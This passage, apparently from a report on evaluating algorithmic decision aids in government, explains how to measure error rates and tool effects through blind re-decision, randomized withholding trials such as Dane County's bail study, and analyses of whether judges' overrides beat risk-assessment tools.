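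A large sample cannot make up for a lenient standard. The Board's 2022 figure was based on 1,779 drafts and had a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so it was a precise estimate of how often reviewers found an undebatable error in a draft. That is a much narrower measure than how often the Board was wrong.

### When the reviewers disagree

Two competent people can read the same file and reach different results. GAO's 2002 report describes a hypothetical veteran who dates a back injury in service to 1951 in one statement and 1953 in another. One official may decide the discrepancy makes him unreliable, while another may think it trivial after half a century. The Board told its reviewers not to record an error in such cases. The report also mentions a 1997 analysis of about 50 cases in which the Board had granted benefits that a regional office had refused. In most of them, the Board had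 the same evidence but weighed it differently.

If an evaluator treats every disagreement with a reviewer as an error, the error rate will be too high. Suppose there are two possible outcomes, and that the official and both reviewers are each wrong in 10% of cases, independently of one another. One reviewer working alone would disagree with the official in 18% of cases, nearly twice the official's true error rate. With two reviewers, the results would look like this:

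| Reviewers' answers | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both agree with the official | 73% |
| Both disagree with the official | 9% |
| They disagree with each other | 18% |

The 9% is close to the true error rate, and the official is wrong in nine-tenths of those cases, so the evaluator can call them probable errors. The 18% in the last row are contested cases, and a third reviewer's vote doesn't make them certain. An honest evaluator would report both figures and the final error rate after the reviewers resolved their disagreements.

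The evaluator can also compare how often reviewers disagree with officials and how often they disagree with each other. In this example both rates are 18%, so there is no sign that officials make more mistakes than reviewers. If reviewers disagreed with officials 28% of the time but with each other only 18% of the time, officials would be making more than twice as many mistakes as reviewers, under the same assumptions.

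Reviewers' mistakes are correlated because the same cases are difficult for everyone and because reviewers who trained in the same agency may share its misreading of a rule. Two reviewers who share a misreading will both agree with a wrong decision. Including reviewers from outside the agency, such as retired judges or lawyers who represent applicants, makes this less likely.

High disagreement among reviewers is itself a finding. If experienced reviewers split on a third of asylum files, the outcome for many applicants depends on who gets their case, and no one can show that a tool is accurate to within a few points. GAO suggested in 2002 that the veterans' department write hypothetical claims and give the same ones to many officials to see how much their answers varied. This can show which rules need clarifying because officials read them differently, though it can't give an error rate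 for real cases.

### Software that checks draft decisions

Reviewing files by hand is slow, so an agency may want software to do some of the checking. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which runs the largest US disability benefit system, built a tool called Insight that checks written decisions for about 30 kinds of defect. Staff who review appeals have had it since 2017, and staff who draft hearing decisions have had it since 2018.

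Insight extracts the findings and reasons from the text, combines them with data the agency already holds, and applies fixed rules and machine learning. For example, it can compare a claimant's date of birth with the age-related rule that the decision cites. It then flags possible problems to the user and links to the relevant policy. Glaze and colleagues stress that Insight does not decide any part of the case or tell staff how to fix a problem.

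*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019), an audit by the agency's inspector general, describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases at the appeals level. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who did not, and senior staff returned 12.6% of their cases for more work, compared with 21.5%. The differences are encouraging, but analysts chose whether to use the tool. More careful analysts may have been more likely to use it, or analysts may have used it on cases that suited it.

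A second internal study found that two of the flags were right more than 86% of the time. That figure does not account for defects Insight missed, and one user told the auditors about legal errors that it had not flagged. The auditors could not determine whether the tool had improved drafts of hearing decisions or reduced the number of decisions that the appeals level sent back, because the agency had not collected the data.

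The agency later reported that decisions written with Insight had 31% fewer quality flags, according to an inspector general's report quoted by Social Security News (2020). If these are Insight's own flags, as the wording suggests, the result is partly circular. A writer who edits the text until a warning disappears will have fewer flags, whether or not the decision is right. In 2022 Glaze and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the agency's quality programme or its software, wrote that formal evaluation of Insight's effect on accuracy was still limited.

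Software like this is good at finding contradictions, missing steps, wrong dates and rules that do not apply. It can check every draft before the decision reaches anyone, while human reviewers see only a sample. The agency's data analysts also charted which errors were common everywhere and which recurred in one office or with one judge, so that the agency could train the right people.

But Insight mainly checks the written decision, not the evidence behind it. If a judge overlooks a hospital report and writes a consistent decision without mentioning it, the draft may pass every check. Newer language models can read the whole file, which could reduce this limitation. An agency would still need blind human decisions to measure how often such a checker is right, particularly if the checker resembles the model that made the recommendation and could repeat its mistakes.

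## Randomly withholding the tool's recommendation

Deciding a sample of cases again can show how many decisions are wrong, but not whether a tool has made them better or worse. If an agency finds a 9% error rate after introducing a tool, the rate without it might have been 12% or 6%. In a withholding trial, officials see the recommendation in a randomly chosen share of their cases, and the evaluator can measure the tool's effect by comparing those cases with the rest.

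### How the trial works

The agency runs the tool on every case, stores the output, and randomly selects the cases in which the official sees the recommendation. These cases form the shown arm of the trial, and the rest form the hidden arm, where officials decide as they did before the tool existed.

Because the agency has stored the hidden recommendations, the evaluator can calculate an agreement rate in both arms. The rate in the hidden arm shows how often officials match the tool's recommendation without seeing it, and the difference between the arms shows how much more often they match it when they see it. The evaluator also records what happens to people in each arm, such as whether they miss court.

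Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, which is enough to measure the tool's overall effect on decisions and outcomes. Measuring its effect on errors requires two further assumptions when the decision prevents some outcomes from being observed, as in bail cases.

First, the recommendation must affect the person only through the official's decision. This would fail if a judge told defendants that the tool had rated them dangerous and they behaved differently as a result, or if other staff used the recommendation, for example to choose how closely to supervise someone after release. Second, showing the recommendation in one case must not change decisions in other cases, as it could if officials learned to predict the tool's recommendations.

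### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, began using the Public Safety Assessment in spring 2017. The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School tested it there from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. At hearings lasting three to seven minutes, a judicial officer called a commissioner chose mainly between a signature bond, which let the defendant leave without paying anything, and cash bail, which required a deposit first.

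*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how the county assigned cases by case number. In even-numbered cases, staff gave the commissioner and the lawyers a printout of the scores and the recommendation. In odd-numbered cases, the software blocked staff from printing it. Clerks assigned the numbers in sequence, and none of the officials the researchers spoke to could think of a way to manipulate them. Everyone at the hearing could also see the number, so anyone could notice if a printout was missing.

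One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the great majority of the cases. He told the researchers that he liked the tool and that it improved his decisions. When they asked, he said he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. An earlier version of the paper (2024) gives the number of cases for each combination of recommendation and decision.

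| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, commissioner a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, commissioner cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0 points, 95% confidence interval about 2 to 10 points). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, rose from about 0.30 to 0.43. The commissioner would have agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, so if the county had reported only the 75.5% agreement rate, a reader could easily have thought that the tool was shaping most decisions.

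The 5.6 points are a net figure. If the printout moved some decisions towards the recommendation and others away from it, the total number of changed decisions was higher.

The share of defendants who got cash bail was almost the same whether the tool's recommendation was hidden (25.2%) or shown (25.6%). The tool therefore had more effect on which defendants got cash bail than on how many did, and the researchers needed to find out whether the commissioner was choosing the right people when the recommendation was shown.

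### Why hidden outcomes cancel out

The commissioner can make two kinds of error. One is to give the lenient decision, a signature bond, to someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is to give the strict decision, cash bail, to someone who would have caused no trouble under a signature bond. The evaluator can count errors of the first kind but not the second, because no one can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved under a signature bond.

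Let $s$ be the share of cases with a strict decision, and $f$ the share of all cases in which the decision was lenient and the outcome was bad. Let $b$ be the share of people who would have had a bad outcome if everyone had received leniency. Some of the people in $b$ did receive leniency, and they make up $f$. The rest, $b - f$, received a strict decision, which was correct by this standard. The remaining strict decisions, $s - (b - f)$, were unnecessary. Adding the two kinds of error gives

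$$\text{error rate} = f + s - (b - f) = s + 2f - b.$$

The evaluator can observe $s$ and $f$ but not $b$. However, random assignment means that $b$ is the same in both arms, apart from chance, so it disappears when the evaluator subtracts one error rate from the other:

$$\text{change in error rate} = (s_{\text{shown}} + 2f_{\text{shown}}) - (s_{\text{hidden}} + 2f_{\text{hidden}}).$$

The trial therefore can't show how often the commissioner was wrong, but it can show whether the tool made errors more or less common. Suppose each arm has 1,000 cases:

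| | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Strict decisions | 300 | 300 |
| Lenient decisions with a bad outcome | 140 | 110 |
| Lenient decisions with no bad outcome | 560 | 590 |
| Total errors if $b$ is 20% | 380 | 320 |
| Total errors if $b$ is 35% | 230 | 170 |

The number of errors depends heavily on $b$, but the tool prevents 60 of them in both cases. The formula counts $f$ twice because the number of strict decisions has stayed the same. If the commissioner was strict with 30 more people who would have had a bad outcome, he or she must also have been lenient with 30 more who would not, and each swap removes two errors.

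Comparing only the bad outcomes can make the tool look successful even when it increases total errors. Suppose that showing the recommendation instead leads to 400 strict decisions, 110 lenient decisions with a bad outcome and 490 without one. Bad outcomes under leniency still fall by 30. But the commissioner is strict with 100 more people, 70 of whom would have caused no trouble, so total errors rise by 40.

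That total gives an unnecessary strict decision the same weight as a missed court date or a new crime. If an unnecessary strict decision has $w$ times that weight instead, the change per 1,000 cases is $70w - 30$, so the tool is worth using only if $w$ is below about 0.43. How to weigh the two errors is a question of law and policy, so the agency should settle it before it sees the results.

### Errors in the interim data

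*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the counts needed to apply the formula to Dane County. In the hidden arm, 238 of the 943 defendants got cash bail, and 211 of those with a signature bond committed a new crime, according to the county's records. In the shown arm, 243 of the 948 defendants got cash bail, and 202 of those with a signature bond committed a new crime.

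| | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail ($s$) | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Signature bond and a new crime ($f$) | 22.4% | 21.3% |
| $s + 2f$ | 70.0% | 68.2% |

The commissioner's error rate in the hidden arm could have been anywhere from 22% to 48%, depending on how the people given cash bail would have behaved under a signature bond. The data still give an estimate of the change, a fall of just under 2 points. The same calculation gives small increases in errors when the outcome is a missed court date or a violent crime. All three differences are well within the margin of error.

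Using updated outcome data and adjusting for differences between cases, Ben-Michael and colleagues later found no significant change in the commissioner's error rate, even though agreement with the tool had risen.

The interim data could have missed a real improvement, though. Without adjustments, the margin of error for new crimes is about 7 points. If the printout changed only 6% of decisions, it could have lowered the error rate by at most 6 points. Adjusting for case characteristics narrows the margin, but the interim result is still better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one.

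The measure of error also has a weakness, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime under a signature bond, even if bail did nothing to stop them. Cash bail did not always mean detention, since some defendants paid and went home. In the interim data, 110 of the 481 people with cash bail still committed a new crime.

Dane County also did not meet the assumption that the recommendation affects people only through the decision. According to Greiner and colleagues, the commissioner usually referred to the printout aloud when announcing a decision, with the defendant in the room. The commissioner also rarely specified a level of supervision. Pretrial staff followed the tool's suggested level in the shown arm but used their own judgement in the hidden arm, so people with signature bonds could get different supervision depending on their arm. If better supervision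 reduced bad outcomes under leniency by one point in the shown arm, $b$ would no longer cancel, and the tool would appear to improve the commissioner's decisions by one point more than it did.

### How the tool would have done alone

No defendant in the trial had a decision made by the tool alone, but the data still allow a comparison between the tool and the commissioner. When the tool recommended cash bail and the commissioner chose a signature bond, the evaluator can see whether bail would have been unnecessary. When the recommendation and the decision were both cash bail, the evaluator can't see this, but the comparison isn't affected because the two matched. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the tool recommended a signature bond and the commissioner required cash. These were only 9% of cases where the recommendation was withheld and 7% of cases where it was shown, so Ben-Michael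 and colleagues could calculate a fairly narrow range for the difference between the two.

The tool did worse than the commissioner. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the commissioner, and following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail significantly more often. With violent crime as the outcome, the tool's overall error rate was also significantly higher. For missed court dates, the commissioner was clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail counted for at least 1.63 times as much as a missed date. The researchers tried relative weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the tool was clearly better for any of the three outcomes.

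They also gave the facts behind the scores to Llama 3, an open-weight language model from 2024, and asked it to choose. It was harsher than the commissioner and made more errors. The result is weak evidence about the language models available in late 2026, but the exercise shows that an evaluator can use one trial to test a tool that officials never saw, if the tool can produce a recommendation from the stored files.

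### The final results

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers all 30 months of cases, with two years of follow-up. The printout moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout, compared with 58% when he did not. Most of the difference was in bail of $500 or less, which was set for 30% of these defendants with the printout and 19% without it.

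These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New criminal activity occurred in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it. The researchers also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. They found neither measurable harm from the tool nor the benefits the county had hoped for.

Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The tool may not have separated high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where defendants missed court at fairly similar rates despite having different scores for that risk. Bail may also have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave under a signature bond but not under cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect tool could have reduced misconduct by at most about 5 percentage points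 compared with giving everyone a signature bond.

The second explanation matters beyond bail. Before an agency buys a tool to target a measure such as an inspection or a training course, it should check that the measure works, because more accurate targeting will not help anyone if it doesn't.

The results come from one county and mostly from one commissioner, so they don't show that the Public Safety Assessment is useless everywhere. The same researchers have been running trials elsewhere.

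### A child-protection trial with a different result

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a tool for child-protection workers in a large Colorado county and found a benefit. When someone reports a possible case of abuse or neglect, a team of about five workers decides within minutes whether to send an investigator. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for how likely the agency is to remove the child from home within two years. The score mainly summarises the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation, which the team reads.

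From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly selected the households for which teams could see the score. The trial covered 4,681 children. Teams could ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available. The investigators who visited families could not see it, so any effect is more likely to have come through the team's decision.

Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the tool. The overall rate of investigation did not change, but teams investigated more of the children in danger of harm and fewer of those in better health.

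Grimon and Mills had a major advantage over the Dane County researchers because hospital records covered every child in the trial, whether or not the agency investigated the family. They could therefore compare outcomes in the two groups directly, without the cancellation formula.

An agreement rate would probably have missed this benefit in Colorado, because access to the tool did not lead teams to investigate more children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score freed workers to discuss things it left out, such as the family's structure and recent changes at home. In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the commissioner followed the tool more often, but outcomes did not improve.

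The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper put the fall in injury admissions at 29%. The main hospital results cover only the 3,431 children referred in the first year. The researchers had not planned this restriction, but they report that the results hold in the full sample. Gaps in harm between racial, ethnic and income groups appeared to narrow, but the change was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills also cite a similar trial at another agency that was too small to detect effects on children, partly because of pandemic disruption.

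### Comparing before and after

If an agency has already given a tool to everyone, an evaluator may have to compare results before and after its introduction. Megan Stevenson did this in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) for the 2011 Kentucky law that Albright also studied. Judges changed how they set bail after the law, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also increased.

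Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges gave longer sentences to people with high risk scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency, although the tool counted it as a sign of high risk. This was not necessarily a mistake, because a sentence also reflects how much someone is to blame.

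These studies cover whole states over several years, so unlike a short trial, they can show a tool's influence fading. But they are weaker evidence about what caused a change. In Dane County, for example, a new rule cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48 in the year before the trial. During the trial, the county stopped requiring drug tests for every defendant and began sending mandatory text reminders of court dates to people under supervision. A before-and-after study could have credited the tool with jail time that the new rule saved or court appearances that the reminders produced. In the randomised trial, these reforms applied to both arms.

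Researchers can reduce this problem with a comparison group, as Albright did in Kentucky, or with randomly assigned judges, as Angelova and colleagues did. But if an agency has not yet introduced a tool, a trial that randomly withholds the tool's recommendation requires fewer assumptions.

### Is it fair to withhold advice?

Officials may object that a withholding trial denies some people a better-informed decision because their case numbers are odd rather than even. The Colorado results lend this objection some support. If the estimates are right, some children in the group without the tool suffered injuries that the tool could have helped prevent.

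But nobody knew that before the trial. The tool might have had no effect, as in Dane County, or made decisions worse. Without a trial, an agency either withholds a helpful tool from everyone or gives everyone an untested one. People whose cases are decided without the recommendation still get the ordinary process, with the same evidence and rights. Agencies also often introduce software one office at a time, so some people wait for it anyway. Choosing the order at random is at least as fair as starting with the most convenient office.

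The objection becomes stronger as evidence builds that the tool helps. The agency should therefore decide in advance when to check the results and what would make it stop the trial early. If the tool works, the agency should offer it in every case, as the Colorado agency did when its trial ended. It should also withhold only the recommendation, not the underlying facts. If the tool's search finds an outstanding warrant or a missing medical report, the official needs to know about it whether or not the recommendation is withheld.

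If the law requires officials to consider a tool's output, the agency may need legal authority to withhold it. A trial could instead compare two versions of the tool, or two ways of presenting the same result.

### Learning, rare outcomes and drift

Officials who see recommendations in half of their cases may learn to predict them in the other half. Hanson told the researchers that as he became more familiar with the tool, he got better at guessing its recommendations when they were hidden. This would make the two arms more alike, so comparing them would understate the tool's influence. If familiarity had raised agreement in the hidden arm by 3 points, for example, the true effect on agreement would have been about 8.6 points rather than 5.6.

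Repeat defendants cause a similar problem, because a commissioner may remember a score from an earlier hearing. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used only each person's first arrest. Researchers can also assign people rather than cases, as the Access to Justice Lab has done in three trials elsewhere. Assigning whole offices or officials would prevent most of what is learned in one arm from affecting decisions in the other, but an agency with only 20 officials would have too few for a precise result.

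Rare outcomes require very large trials. About 6% of defendants in the interim Dane County data committed a violent crime. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 6% to 5%, a trial would need about 8,100 cases in each arm. The county had roughly 2,200 eligible hearings a year, so the trial would take more than seven years. Detecting a fall in all new crime from 28% to 25% would need about 3,400 cases in each arm, or around three years of hearings.

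Where later events are too rare, or are weak evidence of whether a decision was right, the evaluator can combine the trial with blind re-decision. In an asylum trial, caseworkers would get the machine-written summary in a random half of cases, and reviewers would re-decide a sample from each half. The evaluator could then estimate the summary's effect on decisions from the difference between the two error rates, without knowing what happened to applicants afterwards.

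A trial's results can also go out of date. Dane County began assigning cases in 2017 and got its final report in 2024. The Public Safety Assessment is a fixed points system, but a supplier may replace the language model behind a summary tool several times in that time. Officials' habits also change, as they did in Kentucky and Virginia.

An agency can deal with drift by continuing to withhold the recommendation in a small random share of cases after the main trial. If it makes 20,000 decisions a year and withholds the recommendation in 5% of them, officials will decide 1,000 cases without it, enough to measure the tool's effect on agreement each year to within about 3 percentage points. To measure the effect on errors, reviewers would still have to decide a sample of cases again. The agency should record which version of the tool produced each recommendation, or it won't be able to tell whether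 a change came from the software or from the officials.

After several years, officials who have come to rely on a tool may do worse without it than they did before it arrived. Comparing cases with and without the recommendation would then show how much they now depend on the tool, and could make it look more useful than it was when the agency bought it.

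## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

A withholding trial shows whether officials decide better when they can see a tool's recommendation, but not whether their overrides improve on it. Officials may override in response to relevant information that the tool lacks, or in response to noise. An agency needs to know which is more common before it decides how freely officials should override.

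### Why an override count is not enough

Officials A and B in the earlier example overrode the tool equally often, but A corrected 50 errors and B only five. An override count also combines two kinds of disagreement. A judge may agree with the tool about who is riskiest but want to release more people than it recommends, or may think the tool has ranked people in the wrong order. An evaluator can test the judge's ranking because it is a prediction, but how many people to release is a policy question.

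Override rates can also change when officials have learned nothing new about a case. Albright concluded that recommendations in Kentucky shielded judges from blame for lenient decisions, which would reduce overrides regardless of what the judges knew.

Officials sometimes have information that a tool lacks. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They searched for simple rules that reproduced each magistrate's decisions from court data. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions fitted none of the rules that worked well. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions, and every one involved a data or form error, out-of-county charges missing from the data, or a case detail the data did not capture. A tool that relied on the same data would miss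 these things too.

An explanation for an unusual decision doesn't show that the decision was right, though. A single magistrate reached the same result in similar cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Some overrides would therefore depend on which magistrate was on duty.

### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues developed a way to test whether overrides make bail decisions more accurate. They applied it to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for people with the top score for a new arrest, about 16% of cases. The researchers defined misconduct as either missing a court date or being arrested again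 before the case ended.

Judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, which judge a defendant saw was close to random. Differences between judges' results were therefore unlikely to come from differences in their cases.

A direct comparison of misconduct rates would still be unfair, because a strict judge can keep misconduct low by releasing only the safest people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of the judge's overrides is

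$$\Delta = M_{\text{judge}} - M_{\text{tool}},$$

where $M$ is the misconduct rate among the people released. A positive $\Delta$ means that the judge did worse than the tool. A judge who agreed with the tool's ranking but wanted a different release rate would release the same people as the adjusted tool, so $\Delta$ would be zero.

The difficult part is estimating $M_{\text{tool}}$, because of selective labels: the tool would have released some people whom the judge detained.

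To get around this, the researchers took defendants with scores at or below a certain cut-off. For each judge, they calculated the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a line through the results for all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone in the group were released, which is what the tool would do at that cut-off. For example, if misconduct is 12% for judges who release 80% of the group and 13% for judges who release 90%, a straight line reaches 14% at full release.

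Repeating this for many cut-offs gave a curve for the tool, covering release rates from just under 70% to 100%. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the 84.5% of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, and 14.7% for all defendants.

Finally, the researchers compared each judge with the curve. If a judge released 84.5% of defendants and 16.2% of those released committed misconduct, $\Delta$ would be 2.4 points. In 1,000 cases, about 137 of the people the judge released would commit misconduct, compared with 117 if the tool had chosen whom to release.

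### Results from the mid-Atlantic city

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or about 18% of all recommendations. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points (standard error 0.5), an increase of about 15%.

The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% did worse than they would have done by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% figure is much less certain than the average effect, with a 95% confidence interval from about 42% to 97%.

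Better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates, so an agency could not have identified the better ones by counting overrides. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not distinguish them either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but the margin of error was nearly as large as the difference.

The differences between judges were not just luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose estimated misconduct rate was 1 point above the tool's in the earlier half was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half.

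Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, with the same 90% and 10% estimates as their 2023 working paper. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat its evidence on what makes some judges better as suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample.

### What the better judges knew

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a high-skill and a low-skill group. The high-skill group was defined generously, as any judge with less than a 90% probability of doing worse than the tool. Its misconduct rates were on average 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the low-skill group's were 3.5 points above.

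High-skill and low-skill judges treated the facts that the tool counts, such as prior arrests, in much the same way. The researchers used only those facts to build a model of each group's usual decisions. High-skill judges did better than their model, which suggests that they were making good use of other information. Low-skill judges did worse than theirs, so the other information they used seems to have made their decisions less accurate.

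Much of that other information was in a report that judges read before the hearing. Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people who were charged with violence against an adult or for whom pretrial staff had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, even though those facts did predict misconduct.

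Low-skill judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. High-skill judges showed no clear change. Across all judges, the extra detentions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate among those released.

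In a survey of 28 of the judges, high-skill judges put more weight than low-skill judges on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race. They also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often, while low-skill judges set money bail more often. Supervision or treatment may itself have prevented some misconduct. If so, some of the benefit of high-skill judges' discretion came from choosing better conditions rather than from predicting better.

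### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

A judge whose decisions do badly on defendant misconduct may be doing well on another goal. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, describes judges using risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. These judges were under pressure to get through heavy caseloads, protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions and withstand public scrutiny.

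Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in their city allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A judge with another aim would fail that legal duty, even with good predictions. To test whether judges cared more about serious crime than about missed court dates, the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. Low-skill judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, because judges who were more accurate than the tool tended to be fairer too.

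These are good replies for bail in that city. They would not work for sentencing or asylum decisions, which have other lawful aims.

### Can the extrapolation be trusted?

The results depend on how the detained defendants would have behaved. If the researchers had assumed that all of them would have behaved well, or all badly, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. Random assignment and the extended line narrow this range.

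Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct, which is about 13.2 people in every 100 defendants. If releasing everyone would have raised this to 14.7, the 17 detained people would have added only 1.5, a misconduct rate of about 9%. This rough calculation surprisingly implies that judges detained people who were safer, on average, than those they released. That is possible, since some people stayed in jail only because they could not pay bail. But the margin of error on the 14.7% allows a rate for detained people anywhere from zero to about 20%. When the researchers fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line, the 14.7% fell to 13.5%, which would imply an implausibly low rate of about 2% for detained people.

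The main finding is more robust than this check suggests. In another version of the analysis, the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cut-off, then allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour by the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The method works fairly well here because some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the researchers did not have to extend the line far. The estimate would be much less reliable in a court where every judge detained 40% of low-scoring defendants.

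### Is a new arrest a fair test?

Arrests depend partly on how heavily the police patrol an area, so counting them could favour the tool, which was built partly to predict arrests. A judge who rightly gave less weight to an arrest record that reflected heavy policing could look like a poor predictor.

Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which answers much of the objection. But most people who committed misconduct had only a new arrest, so the 2.4-point estimate still depends heavily on arrests.

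### Following release recommendations in Pittsburgh

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, examines the effects of judges rejecting advice to release defendants. According to APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2024*, the data came from Pittsburgh Municipal Court in 2017–2019, where defendants were assigned to judges at random.

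When the tool recommended release, 15% of the judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who followed it often released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it rarely. Yet recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups.

This comparison covers everyone assigned to a judge, including people the judge detained, so it does not require estimating how they would have behaved if released. It suggests that many of the stricter judges' overrides detained people without making the public safer. Either the extra people detained were low-risk, or detention prevented some offences but led to others later.

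The judges' reasons also cast doubt on whether they were adding information. They often departed from the tool because they penalised criminal history and serious charges more heavily than it did. New York judges likewise double-counted some factors that their tool already included.

Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the stricter judges followed release recommendations more often, they could release more people and reduce racial disparities without affecting public safety. That is plausible, but random assignment shows the effect of getting a particular judge, not the effect of that judge following the tool. Judges who follow it often may also set better release conditions. The finding also doesn't cover overrides in the other direction, when a judge releases someone the tool would detain.

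### Why the Dane County tool lost to its commissioner

In Dane County, the tool made more errors than the commissioner, while the tool in the mid-Atlantic city outperformed most of the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the study by Angelova and colleagues as the closest to their own, but the two differ in several ways.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Public Safety Assessment, used in many US courts | Points system built and updated using the city's own defendants |
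| Decision-makers | Mostly one commissioner | 62 judges |
| Decision | Signature bond or cash bail | Release or detention, including detention for unpaid bail |
| Tool's strictness | As recommended | Adjusted to each judge's release rate |
| What counts against the tool or judge | Misconduct and unnecessary cash bail | Misconduct among people released |

The difference in strictness could reverse the result by itself. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the commissioner required it in 25%. Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would commit misconduct if they received a lenient decision:

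| | Tool as recommended | Judge | Tool at the judge's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict decisions | 36 | 25 | 25 |
| Unnecessary strict decisions | 24 | 17 | 16 |
| Lenient decisions with misconduct | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Total errors | 32 | 29 | 27 |

In this example, the tool's recommendations are worse than the judge's decisions, but they are better when the tool and the judge are equally strict. A county in this position should consider changing the tool's cut-off before deciding that its scores are useless.

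But strictness may not be the whole explanation. As Danser and colleagues suggested, the Dane County tool may also have ranked people poorly, whereas the mid-Atlantic tool ranked them almost as well as a more sophisticated machine-learning model.

The decision-makers also had different information. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, and the prosecutor was almost never there. In Dane County, the commissioner and the lawyers discussed the case at the hearing, which gave the commissioner more chance to learn information the tool lacked. He may also have been good at the job, like the 10% of mid-Atlantic judges who outperformed their tool.

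But Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that the printout helped him choose his overrides. In cases where the tool recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation did not make him significantly better at recognising which people did not need cash bail.

A newer child-protection trial in Colorado also suggests that discretion can help. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the tool probably did better than the tool would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every family above a certain score would not have helped. The tool never made decisions alone in the trial, so this comparison relies on modelling. But the result is plausible, because the workers knew about the new allegation and could also consider whether an investigation would help the child. Nearly all of the benefit came in complex cases, such as those where workers expressed uncertainty in their notes.

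### Estimating override value in an agency

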